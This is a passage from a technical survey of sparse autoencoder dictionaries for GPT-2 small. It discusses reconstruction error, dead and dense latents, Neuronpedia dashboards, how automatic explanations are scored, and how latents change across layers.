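A compromise is to train on squared error first and add a loss on the model's output only for a short final stage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tunes a trained top-k dictionary on both squared error and KL divergence, rescaling the KL term at each step so that the two contribute equally to the loss. This gave slightly larger gains than full end-to-end training, with much less compute. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone tended to worsen the reconstructions.

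### What the error contains

The most detailed analyses of what dictionaries miss concern other models. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the original activation, and so split the error into two parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r$$

The linear part, *Bx*, is what we would expect if the dictionary were missing latents. For example, if a dictionary has no latent for French, its error on French text will include the French direction, in proportion to that direction's strength in *x*. The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Shrinkage could not explain the linear part, because *Bx* pointed in a quite different direction from *x*. Missing latents explain the remainder, *r*,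 less easily.

In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same L0 had a smaller linear part of the error, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. A better method for choosing latent values reduced the total error by 3–5% and also left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. New dictionaries trained on the nonlinear part did somewhat worse than those trained on the linear part, and their latents were less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions, and adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the damage roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. If GPT-2 small behaves the same way, wider dictionaries would recover some, but not all, of what Bloom's suite misses.

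Some omissions may be a stable result of training. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that a feature can remain in the error if it varies widely enough while the existing latents are off. Dictionaries trained on OpenWebText missed some structure they could usefully have captured, and the clearest cases involved whitespace in computer code.

Work on other models has also found useful information in the error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined the circuit, or set of components, that Gemma 2 2B uses to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the residual-stream errors from this circuit destroyed its performance. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) trained detectors to tell whether a document had been part of a Pythia model's fine-tuning data. The detectors worked less well on reconstructions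 than on the original activations, but detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. Removing the relevant latents to hide evidence that a document was in the data could therefore leave much of that evidence in place.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several measures of what a dictionary misses, including unexplained variance and the share of a circuit's connections that pass through errors, and that these measures are not interchangeable. Unexplained variance can also mislead when one direction dominates the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations but left 33% unexplained once the dominant direction was set aside. GPT-2 small also has a dominant direction, because its first-token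 activations have very large norms, so a variance figure that pools all tokens could hide large errors on the other tokens.

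## Latents that never fire and latents that fire all the time

A latent is called dead if it stays silent over a large number of tokens and dense if it fires on a large share of them, but researchers have chosen very different thresholds for both. Bloom's suite has thousands of dead latents in its first four layers and almost none in later layers. OpenAI's recipe leaves few latents dead, but the same few dense latents keep appearing in its dictionaries. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are errors introduced by training or real signals in the model.

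### How the threshold changes the count

| Source | When a latent counts as dead |
|---|---|
| Marks | No firing in a sample of 8,192 tokens |
| Braun and colleagues | No firing in 500,000 tokens |
| Anthropic, January 2024 | No firing in 2 million tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | No firing in 10 million tokens |
| Bloom's training code | No firing in 5,000 training steps, or about 20 million tokens |
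| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | Firing frequency below a cutoff, typically one token in 10,000 |

If a latent fires on a fraction *f* of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance of missing it in a sample of *N* tokens is

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$$

A sample of 8,192 tokens has only an 8% chance of detecting a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens. A 95% chance takes about 300,000 tokens, and a 99% chance about 460,000. If all 24,576 latents in a dictionary were this rare, a sample would need about a million tokens before the expected number of missed latents fell below one.

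Real firings also come in clusters. A latent for Star Wars may fire several times in one article and then not again for thousands of articles. If it fires five times in each passage where it fires at all, the figure of 300,000 tokens rises to 1.5 million.

Bloom's figure for latents alive at layer 1 is 83%, while Marks found 46% in 8,192 tokens of OpenWebText (54% on other text). Sample size explains most of the gap. In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom pointed out that many latents fire on fewer than one token in 1,000. The latents missing from Marks's sample must be much rarer than that, since a latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens would almost certainly fire at least once in 8,192.

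Marks's counts give a rough estimate of how often live latents fire. At layer 1, Marks saw about 55% of the latents that Bloom counted as alive. If all of them were equally frequent, each would fire about once in 10,000 tokens. At layer 7, Marks saw 96%, which corresponds to about once in 2,500 tokens. These estimates are crude, because Marks's passages were longer than those used to train the dictionaries and latents are not equally frequent, but they suggest that typical latents fire more often in later layers.

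A frequency cutoff, like the one in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, can make the opposite mistake and count a useful latent as dead. A latent that fires once in 50,000 tokens, always on the same rare subject, would fall below the cutoff, although it may be the kind of specific entry an inventory should include.

### Dead latents in Bloom's early layers

Bloom used the same width at every layer, so the percentages are easy to compare. The counts of dead latents below are calculated from them.

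| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 80.0% | 83.4% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Dead latents | 4,915 | 4,080 | 4,915 | 3,367 | 565 | 74 | Almost none |

Altogether about 17,900 of the suite's 294,912 latents are dead, or 6%, and nearly all of them are in layers 0 to 3.

The later layers have so few dead latents because the reduced width left fewer surplus latents to die. The ghost-gradient bug gave dead latents in the early layers little chance of recovering.

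Neither explanation accounts for the difference between layers, because all twelve dictionaries had the same width and bug. If later layers contain more features, as Bloom suggests in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, 24,576 latents may have been too many for layer 0.

In the layer 2 dictionary that Braun and colleagues trained on squared error, about 41,000 of the 46,080 latents were alive, more than at layer 6 or layer 10 and far more than Bloom's dictionary contains. Layer 2 evidently has enough variation to keep that many latents in use. The more likely cause of the dead latents in Bloom's early layers is how strongly the training pushed for sparsity there, since Bloom's layer 2 dictionary uses 19 latents per token and Braun's used about 74. Bloom's layer 0 dictionary has 12 active latents per token, so the average latent fires once in about 2,000 tokens, compared with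 once in about 350 at layer 9. The L1 penalty can more easily switch off a latent for good when that latent rarely helps the reconstruction.

### The firing-frequency histogram

Bloom thought the distribution of firing frequencies was one of the most important things to get right in training, and judged it from a histogram of the base-10 logarithm of each latent's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it fires. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 is at −3, and one that fires on one in 100,000 is at −5.

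A dead latent has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so the code adds a tiny constant to every frequency before taking the log. The dead latents then form a spike at the far left of the histogram. Bloom took a large spike as a sign that the L1 penalty was too strong. In a healthy dictionary, most latents fall between about −5 or −4 and −3, though the exact range depends on the model and the width. Latents above −2 are dense. A few dense latents are probably fine, such as one that marks tokens beginning with a space, but a large number suggests a problem.

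The average frequency equals L0 divided by the width. If every latent in one of Bloom's dictionaries fired on at most one token in 1,000, L0 could not exceed 24.6. L0 is higher than that from layer 3 onwards, so each of those dictionaries must have some latents to the right of −3 on the histogram.

In Bloom's histograms, the latents form two groups, and the group on the right grows with depth. The training report compares this with an earlier Anthropic result, in which a peak near −4 grew and moved left as dictionaries became wider. In Bloom's suite, the width is fixed and the right-hand group just gets larger. The training report also states that "dense" features disappear after layer 5. Bloom probably meant "dead" features, since the share of live latents reaches 100% there.

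For OpenAI's dictionaries, by contrast, Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and found that the distribution of firing frequencies has a single hump and is close to normal on a logarithmic scale. At a fixed *k*, the hump moves toward lower frequencies as the dictionary gets wider, because the same number of active latents is spread over more candidates.

### Dead latents in OpenAI's suite

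Gao and colleagues' finding that the auxiliary loss left almost no latents dead is general and does not give a count for each released dictionary. Wider dictionaries are more prone to dead latents, and the released ones are 16 and 64 times narrower than the 2-million-latent dictionary in which up to 90% died without countermeasures, so both widths probably have few. In the 2-million-latent test, the number of dead latents rose sharply early on and then generally fell if training used the auxiliary loss, matched starting directions for the encoder and decoder, or both.

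Much larger dictionaries show that width alone does not determine the share of dead latents. In OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, 7% of the 16 million latents were dead. Gao and colleagues contrast it with an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

However, an "alive" latent can still fire very rarely. The auxiliary loss acts on latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens, so a latent can avoid it by firing about once in that span. Such a latent would have a 73% chance of never firing in the 3.1 million tokens used for Neuronpedia's layer 8 dashboards.

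A cutoff of one token in 10,000 could make the wide dictionaries look much worse than the narrow ones. With *k* = 32, the average latent fires once in 1,024 tokens at a width of 32,768, and once in 4,096 at a width of 131,072. Suppose, for illustration, that the base-10 logarithms of the firing frequencies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 8% of the latents in the narrow dictionary and 42% in the wide one would then fall below the cutoff, although nearly all the latents in both would fire at least once in 10 million tokens.

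### Dense latents that recur at layer 8

Bloom describes dense latents as those that fire on more than 1% of tokens, or more than 10%. With 32 active latents per token, up to 3,200 latents could pass the 1% threshold, but at most 320 could pass the 10% threshold.

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents by hand in a range of layer 8 dictionaries that differed in width and other training settings. The same ones kept coming back:

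| Latent | Share of tokens | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Later position | About 40% | Fires more and more as the passage goes on |
| Earlier position | About 35% | Fires more towards the start, but not on the first token |
| First token | About 30% | Very strong on the first token, weak elsewhere |
| Repetition | About 20% | Strongest on dates, chapter numbers, repeated phrases and chess notation |

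Together these four account for about 1.25 active latents on an average token, or 4% of the 32 available. The two position latents would probably fire more often if the top-k rule did not cut off their lower values.

The first-token latent is dense because it also fires on many tokens that don't come first. Only 1.6% of the tokens in a 64-token passage come first, so about 95% of this latent's firings must be on other tokens. Its values on those tokens are much smaller, and Gao and colleagues could not interpret them. They suspect interference, meaning that other activations happen to point slightly in the first-token direction. Similarly, the repetition latent fires most strongly on highly repetitive text, but a random sample of its firings usually looks unrelated to repetition.

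Gao and colleagues also found that the ten densest latents often included pairs with almost exactly opposite decoder directions. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have such a partner, and the less dense latent in each pair never looked interpretable.

Dense latents can dominate a dictionary when *k* is very high. The dictionary can learn the *k* directions along which activations vary most and use them on nearly every token, rather than describing each token with a few specialised latents. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this on GPT-2 small from around *k* = 256, and much more at 512, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret. The released suite uses *k* = 32, where a small group of dense latents is the more relevant concern.

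### Training failures or real signals

One reason to treat dense latents as failures is that Bloom found them generally uninterpretable. But he also noted that they help reconstruction "immensely", and in earlier training runs they had produced deceptively good statistics. Training a dictionary on squared error therefore favors dense latents whether or not they correspond to anything the model represents.

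Gao and colleagues interpret the opposite pairs as a symptom of failed optimisation. In their view, the denser latent fires on tokens where it shouldn't, and its partner also fires, which cancels the error.

A dictionary can also have dense latents without being flawed. A latent's value can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents. Suppose the strength of some direction *d* runs from −3 to 3 over different tokens. One latent writes *d* for the positive values, and another writes −*d* for the negative ones. If the strength is rarely zero, one of the two will fire on almost every token, and both will be dense. A model that represents position in a passage at every token could easily have such a quantity.

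These accounts predict different firing patterns. Paired latents have to fire on the same tokens if they cancel each other's errors, but should fire on different tokens if they represent two sides of one quantity. The encoder weights help show which account is right because they determine when a latent fires, whereas similar decoder directions are not enough to decide. If two latents also have opposite encoder weights, a token that activates one will normally suppress the other.

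Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured both. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and give each latent *i* the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where *e* stands for a latent's encoder weights and *d* for its decoder direction. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, so a latent scores close to 1 if its partner is opposite in both respects. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs.) In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

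They found the same trend in a top-k dictionary they trained on layer 11 of GPT-2 small. This is evidence against the cancellation account in that dictionary, since latents with opposite encoder weights should rarely fire together. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues directly, because their pairs came from layer 8 and they reported only the decoder directions.

### Removing the dense directions and retraining

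The main experiment in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* used only Gemma 2 2B, at its last layer, layer 25. Sun and colleagues trained a top-k dictionary on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They deleted that subspace from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

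The new dictionary learned almost no dense latents, while the control dictionary still had many. This held at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. If dense latents were an artifact of the training method, the new dictionary should have learned them too. Longer training did not remove dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

Dense latents therefore depend on something particular in the activations, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it. A dictionary that used dense latents for the directions with the most variance would give the same result, because deleting those directions would remove the reason for learning them. Sun and colleagues tested this possibility in a separate set of Gemma dictionaries. One pair of opposite latents usually matched the direction of greatest variance closely, but the other dense latents mostly overlapped little with even the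 top five such directions.

They also sorted Gemma's dense latents into types and tested some of them by intervening on the model. Three of the types show what a dense signal could be for:

- **Position.** Some latents track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. A model always needs this information, for example to predict a full stop.
- **Confidence.** Near the end of the model, some latents lie largely in directions that barely affect which token scores highest. Removing certain ones changed how spread out the predictions were, much more than removing random latents did. The effect shrank when the final normalisation was held fixed, so the model seems to use these directions to adjust its confidence.
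- **The current topic.** Some opposite pairs in the middle layers switch when the subject changes. Pushing the model towards one partner often moved its continuation towards the topic on which that partner had fired earlier in the same text.

The topic latents would be hard to include in an inventory even if they are real. A language model called 2–5% of the continuations unclear when it judged them against examples from the same text, but 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a latent may represent whatever the current text is about, in which case no fixed label will describe it.

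Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace without aligning with the individual signals in it, because latents that often fire together can be combined in many ways that give the same reconstruction.

Of the results from these tests, only the opposite pairs at layer 11 apply directly to GPT-2 small. The position latents apply by analogy, because Gao and colleagues had independently found similar latents at layer 8. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 small has the confidence or topic latents, and the retraining test would have to be repeated on its activations.

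The first-token latent suggests that a dense latent can be partly real and partly noise. The first token's activation really is unusually long, but Braun and colleagues found that at layer 10 the component along almost the same direction hardly matters at later tokens. If layer 8 is similar, the latent represents something real on the first token, but the firings that make it dense hardly matter to the model.

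## What a Neuronpedia dashboard shows and what it proves

An inventory of latents also needs an explanation of each one, and for GPT-2 small, people usually look for it on the latent's Neuronpedia dashboard. The evidence there can support a claim about what a latent responds to, but it rarely supports everything the latent's short label suggests.

### Which latents have a page

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists eight releases for the model, six of them sets of sparse autoencoders:

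| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first suite |
| February 2024 | Bloom's residual-stream suite |
| March 2024 | Dictionaries for attention |
| May 2024 | Braun and colleagues' end-to-end and ordinary dictionaries |
| June 2024 | OpenAI's top-k suite |
| July 2024 | Bloom's dictionaries for studying feature splitting |
| November 2026 | ICA Lens, by Liu, Han and colleagues |
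| November 2026 | The model's own MLP neurons |

Neuronpedia at first had pages for only the first 3,000 or so latents of each layer in Bloom's suite, about 12% of the total. Bloom later uploaded the rest and thought most of the pages looked good, apart from those for dead latents in the first four layers. Because dead latents also have pages, there are about 17,900 fewer usable entries than pages.

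### One latent, part by part

Latent 10256 in Bloom's dictionary for the input of block 6 is a convenient example. Neuronpedia built this dictionary's pages from 24,576 OpenWebText passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all. Bloom trained the dictionary on passages of the same length from the same collection, so the pages show how its latents behave on text like the training data.

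The top-activating texts are the passages in which the latent reached its highest values, with shading to show its value on each token. They are good evidence of what activates the latent most strongly but weak evidence of what it usually does, because they are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Neuronpedia gives latent 10256 a density (firing frequency) of 0.099%. That is about 3,100 firings in 3.1 million tokens, so someone who reads the top 20 has seen 0.6% of them.

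The activation histogram shows how often the latent takes each nonzero value, and so whether the top examples are typical or are rare exceptions among much weaker firings. If most firings are weak, an explanation based on the top texts leaves most of the latent's behaviour untested. The histogram doesn't show what the weaker firings have in common, so a reader has to look at texts from the lower part of the range.

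The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens don't depend on any text. They come from multiplying the latent's decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>* by the output vector *u<sub>v</sub>* that GPT-2 small uses to score each vocabulary token *v*:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot d_i$$

The page lists the ten highest and ten lowest scores. For latent 10256, all ten promoted tokens begin with an opening parenthesis, with scores from 0.84 to 1.03. The suppressed tokens include "ysis", "uyomi", "GOODMAN" and "google", with scores from −0.60 to −0.67, and have no obvious theme. Any direction, even a random one, has ten lowest-scoring tokens among the roughly 50,000 in the vocabulary, so a list means little unless it has a clear theme, which is evidence that the direction favours those tokens.

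Even then, the scores measure only the latent's direct effect on the output. Blocks 6 to 11 also process the residual stream before the output, and they may use the latent's direction for something else.

Promoted tokens also don't uniquely identify a latent. In the same dictionary, latents 10007 and 21474 share eight of their ten promoted tokens, mostly closing quotation marks joined to other punctuation. Their densities are 1.092% and 0.490%, so although they write similar things to the stream, they cannot be firing under the same conditions. A reader would have to compare the texts they fire on to find the difference. Each page also lists the latents whose directions are closest to its own, which helps readers find such pairs.

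Two controls let a reader go beyond the stored evidence. One, the live test, runs GPT-2 small on any text the reader types and shows the latent's value on each token. A reasonable guess is that latent 10256 fires where a parenthesis is likely to open. A reader could test this with sentences that invite a parenthesis and similar ones that don't. The result applies only to the sentences tried, but one clear failure is enough to reject the guess. On longer text, a failure might come from the dictionary's poor performance beyond 128 tokens rather than from a wrong guess.

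Steering adds the latent's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, at a strength the user chooses. If this made parentheses more common, it would show that the direction can produce them, but not that the model normally relies on this latent to produce them, especially if the effect needed a strength far above the latent's usual values.

A reader can also start with a passage and search for latents. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 6-res-jb* page has one search that runs the passage through the model and finds the latents that respond most, and another that lists the strongest latents on each token. A density threshold filters out very common latents. These searches are useful for finding candidates, but the strongest latent on a passage may not be the one that best describes it.

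The pages for Braun and colleagues' dictionaries have extra panels. For one layer 6 latent, a panel lists the three residual stream coordinates with the most weight in the latent's direction. Each accounts for 0.4–0.5% of the total absolute weight, compared with 0.13% if all 768 coordinates had equal weight. The latent is therefore spread over many coordinates and doesn't correspond to a single one.

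### From similar examples to a meaning

People often look at the top texts, notice that they are alike, and conclude that the latent means whatever the texts have in common. That conclusion takes several steps, and each needs different evidence:

1. **The strongest examples share property X.** The page can show this directly, but the examples will usually share other properties too.
2. **The weaker firings also involve X.** This needs a sample from the whole range of values.
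3. **The latent fires whenever X is present.** The top texts can't establish this, because they leave out every text on which the latent stayed silent. It needs examples of X chosen without looking at the latent.
4. **The same holds on other kinds of text.** A latent that looks specific on web pages may have another trigger in, say, a programming language that is rare there.
5. **GPT-2 small represents X and uses this latent's direction for it.** This needs experiments that change the activations, which a later section covers.

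The second step often fails, as it does for the repetition latent at layer 8. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They think top-k dictionaries do better here than ReLU ones because the top-k rule sets many weak values to zero.

For the third step, they give an example from earlier work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. One unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" still got a high score. The explanation covered all the firings but also wrongly predicted firing on many other tokens.

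A test can miss the mistake. Suppose "stop" appears once in 10,000 tokens, and the test uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The top excerpts all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", so both the broad and the narrow explanation predict them correctly. There is only about a 3% chance that any of the random excerpts contains "stop", so the two explanations will nearly always get the same score. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

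### Precision and recall with n-grams

The remedy is to measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Precision is the share of tokens picked out by an explanation that make the latent fire. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the explanation picks out. The explanation "every 'stop'" has perfect recall for the "don't stop" unit but poor precision.

Measuring precision for explanations in English is expensive, because a language model has to judge a great deal of text on which the latent is silent. Gao and colleagues therefore used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that writes explanations as short token patterns, or n-grams:

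1. Take up to 16 random texts on which the latent fires.
2. Cut each text from the left, to find the shortest ending that still gives at least half the original activation.
3. Replace each remaining token with a padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Add a padding token at the start, to check whether the pattern depends on its position in the passage.
5. Combine the patterns and measure recall on up to 16 other firings.

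For the "don't stop" unit, the second step would keep the word before "stop", because the unit wouldn't fire without it. The method also starts from firings chosen at random, not the strongest ones, so it avoids the bias of the top examples.

Gao and colleagues show two contrasting latents, without saying which model they come from. The patterns for the first have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they are almost always right when they match but miss nearly half of the latent's firings. The example texts suggest that this latent responds to pranks and puns, and a few fixed patterns might well cover only some of those. The second latent seems to involve digits in dates, times and codes, and its patterns have a precision of only 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

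Low scores could mean that the latent has no coherent meaning, or that its rule is too complex for n-grams, which capture only very simple patterns. A latent for sarcasm, if there were one, would also score badly. High scores are easier to interpret, except for dense latents, which get them almost automatically because a pattern that matches every token has perfect recall and a precision equal to the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires. In a dictionary with 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so this pattern has a precision of 0.25. For a latent that fires on 90% of tokens, the precision is 0.9.

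Precision and recall also ignore how strongly a latent fires. Gao and colleagues' answer was to test the explanations of a whole dictionary at once. They used the n-gram patterns to predict a value *s* for each latent in place of its true value *a*, and multiplied the predictions by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

which is the scale that minimises the squared error. They then decoded the predicted values and inserted the result at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The model's loss now depends only on what the explanations capture, and a mistake about a common latent costs more than one about a rare latent. The explanations recovered more of the model's behaviour than bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. Wider dictionaries with fewer active latents did better. Bigrams are a low bar, but this is closer to what an inventory requires than a collection of convincing pages, because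 it tests all the explanations together.

### How automatic explanations are written and scored

Language models write most of the labels because 294,912 pages are too many for people to read. Many labels for Bloom's suite carry the tag "oai_token-act-pair", which refers to the method of Bills and colleagues. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes the method. The explainer, a language model, receives five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a short description. For units that fire on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt singles out the tokens with nonzero values.

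To score the description, a language model uses it to predict the activation on each token of some new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The excerpts are either all random or a mixture of random and top-activating ones, and an overly broad explanation can score well on the mixture. Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

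Some Neuronpedia pages have labels from two explainers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and comparing them gives a rough check on the labels. For latent 15353 at layer 5, both labels mention the letter "j". For latent 2959 at layer 6, one label is about opposing viewpoints and the other is about back-and-forth debates, which are related but would predict activation on different texts. The labels for latent 3576 at layer 5 have little in common, since one is "product descriptions and technical specifications" and the other is about numerical identifiers in media content. Another layer 6 latent has one label about software updates and one about formal announcements.

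When two labels disagree this much, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both explainers may have been given the same top examples and made the same mistake. Some labels are so vague that they could fit almost any latent, such as "specifically highlighted phrases", Neuronpedia's label for one layer 6 latent. These few pages show that such problems occur but not how common they are.

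Neuronpedia also offers a newer method for more capable explainer models. It shows the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the token at the peak, and the ten tokens the latent most promotes. The promoted tokens help it label latents whose meaning lies in what they predict. The method can also fail, and for one latent of Google's Gemma 3, Neuronpedia displays the explainer's working notes instead of a label.

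Neuronpedia has a page for every latent in Bloom's suite, but a page doesn't mean that the latent has a tested explanation. Latent 22578 at layer 6 and latent 6 at layer 0 have no explanation on the site, and a latent in OpenAI's 2023 suite has an explanation but is marked "No Scores". Anyone can add explanations and scores. No one has published a count of how many GPT-2 small latents have explanations, or how many of those have scores, though the site's data exports and API would make one possible.

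A good score also doesn't prove that a latent represents a single feature. If a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, an explanation that lists both can predict its firings perfectly. When a latent rarely fires, even a useless explanation can look excellent in a test on random text. For latent 10256, "never fires" would be right on 99.9% of tokens.

### The latents that carry the most activation

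Averages over all latents can hide another problem, because a few latents do much more of the work than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures this with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on a token *x*:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j(x)}$$

If three latents have values of 6, 3 and 1 on a token, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. The benchmark averages each latent's dominance over tokens, sorts each dictionary's latents into quarters by that average, and samples 20 latents from each quarter. It excludes latents that fire in fewer than 80 passages.

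For each latent, a language model is given 20 top-activating passages, without the activation values, and asked to write an explanation of at most 15 words. It is then given the explanation and three new passages, one each with high, medium and low activation, and has to rank them by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Unlike a yes-or-no question, the ranking tests whether the explanation predicts how strongly the latent fires.

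Across more than 600 dictionaries for several models, the ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but 65% of the dictionaries showed it. It persisted when the explanations could be longer and when the compared latents fired at similar frequencies. Its size depended heavily on which language models served as explainer and judge, ranging from 3 to 19 percentage points across different combinations on six dictionaries.

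For GPT-2 small the evidence is mixed:

| Dictionaries | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant | First quarter minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's top-k suite, converted | 66.5% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 69.6% | −1.4 points |
| Trained for the benchmark, on layer 6 MLP output | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% | +2.7 points |

The dictionaries trained for the benchmark reverse the main finding, but they don't cover the residual stream. The figures for OpenAI's suite combine the stream with attention and MLP outputs. A more serious problem is that the benchmark's tables list between 193 and 1,492 active latents per token for individual dictionaries in this suite, although OpenAI trained them with about 32. The evaluation probably ran them without the top-k rule. The benchmark also omits Bloom's suite, so it doesn't show whether dominant latents are harder to explain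 in either suite as people normally use it.

Dominant latents were also more redundant in the benchmark, where two latents counted as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Results for the GPT-2 small dictionaries trained for the benchmark were again mixed. In the ReLU dictionary with about 65,000 latents, 97% of the redundant pairs with both latents in the same quarter were in the most dominant quarter. In a JumpReLU dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the figure was 0.5%.

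Two latents can be redundant even if they rarely fire on the same tokens. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on words such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. Adding either direction to the residual stream had a similar effect on the model's predictions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this feature sharding, because the dictionary seems to have divided one output direction according to context. The two quotation-mark latents in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary could be another case, but the tokens they promote are not enough to tell. If so, their two pages would have different, accurate labels but describe the same direction in the model.

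### Grouping latents by the tokens around them

A list of top tokens doesn't show which tokens appear together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* tried to recover this information for 2,048 latents in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary. It ran GPT-2 small on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, emails and passages in five languages. For each latent, it built a graph of the 30 tokens that appeared most often near strong activations, linking any two that appeared together at least three times. Two latents with the same token list can have different graphs. For example, "if", "(" and "return" suggest code if they occur together, but a mixture if they occur in separate passages.

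The paper then sorted the latents into ten groups with similar graphs, and checked whether each group contained the same broad type of latent, such as those whose tokens are mainly punctuation or mainly letters. Purity is the share of latents that match the most common type in their group:

| Basis for grouping | Overall purity | Purity of mainly alphabetic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
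| Decoder directions | 0.754 | No such group |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The overall purity for decoder directions is only 0.006 higher, or about a dozen latents, than it would be with all 2,048 latents in one group. Any grouping in which punctuation and other symbols are the most common type in every group has that same baseline purity, which is the share of such latents in the sample. The graphs do pick out one mainly alphabetic group, which disappears when the links are removed, so the links carry some information. But plain token counts do better on both measures.

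For this coarse sorting, leaving the links out of a dashboard's token lists loses little information. The test is weaker evidence about finer distinctions, such as "stop" versus "don't stop", where the neighbouring words matter most and the types used here would be the same for both.

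## How latents change from early to late layers

Language models are commonly described as handling individual words in early layers, phrases and their context in middle layers, and topics and the choice of the next token in late layers. The latents in Bloom's suite roughly fit this description. Some of the change across layers must reflect the model itself, because the input of block 0 contains only tokens and positions. But some of it could come from training every dictionary with the same width and L1 coefficient.

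### Examples from each depth

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom gives examples from three layers. One latent at layer 2 fires on "c" where the tokenizer has split a word that starts with that letter. A latent at layer 5 fires over short stretches of text containing thanks or apologies, and one at layer 10 responds to violence and conflict. Another layer 2 latent fits this progression less well because it responds to "President" and promotes presidents' first names, so it already helps predict the next token.

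Bloom called these examples anecdotal. Choosing latents by number avoids favouring the striking ones, and a simple rule is to take those whose index ends in 100. The suite has 300 of them, and web searches turn up Neuronpedia pages for these seven:

| Layer | Latent | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latent 10100 | Chemical substances or materials; gel-based substances or products |
| 2 | Latent 100 | None |
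| 2 | Latent 4100 | None |
| 5 | Latent 13100 | Body parts, specifically the jaw; the word "jaw" |
| 5 | Latent 22100 | Drug addiction and treatment; drug addiction and its effects |
| 8 | Latent 9100 | Phrases with the characters "âĢ" and "Ļ"; negation or denial in speech |
| 10 | Latent 100 | Opting out or agreeing to terms; user consent and opt-out options |

This sample is too small to establish a trend, but it complicates the account. At layer 5, one latent seems to be for a single word and the other for a subject. The two labels at layer 8 appear to conflict, but they may describe the same firings. GPT-2's tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into the tokens "âĢ" and "Ļ", so the latent may fire on contractions such as "don’t". If so, it combines details of spelling and meaning two thirds of the way through the model.

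### Latents for single words

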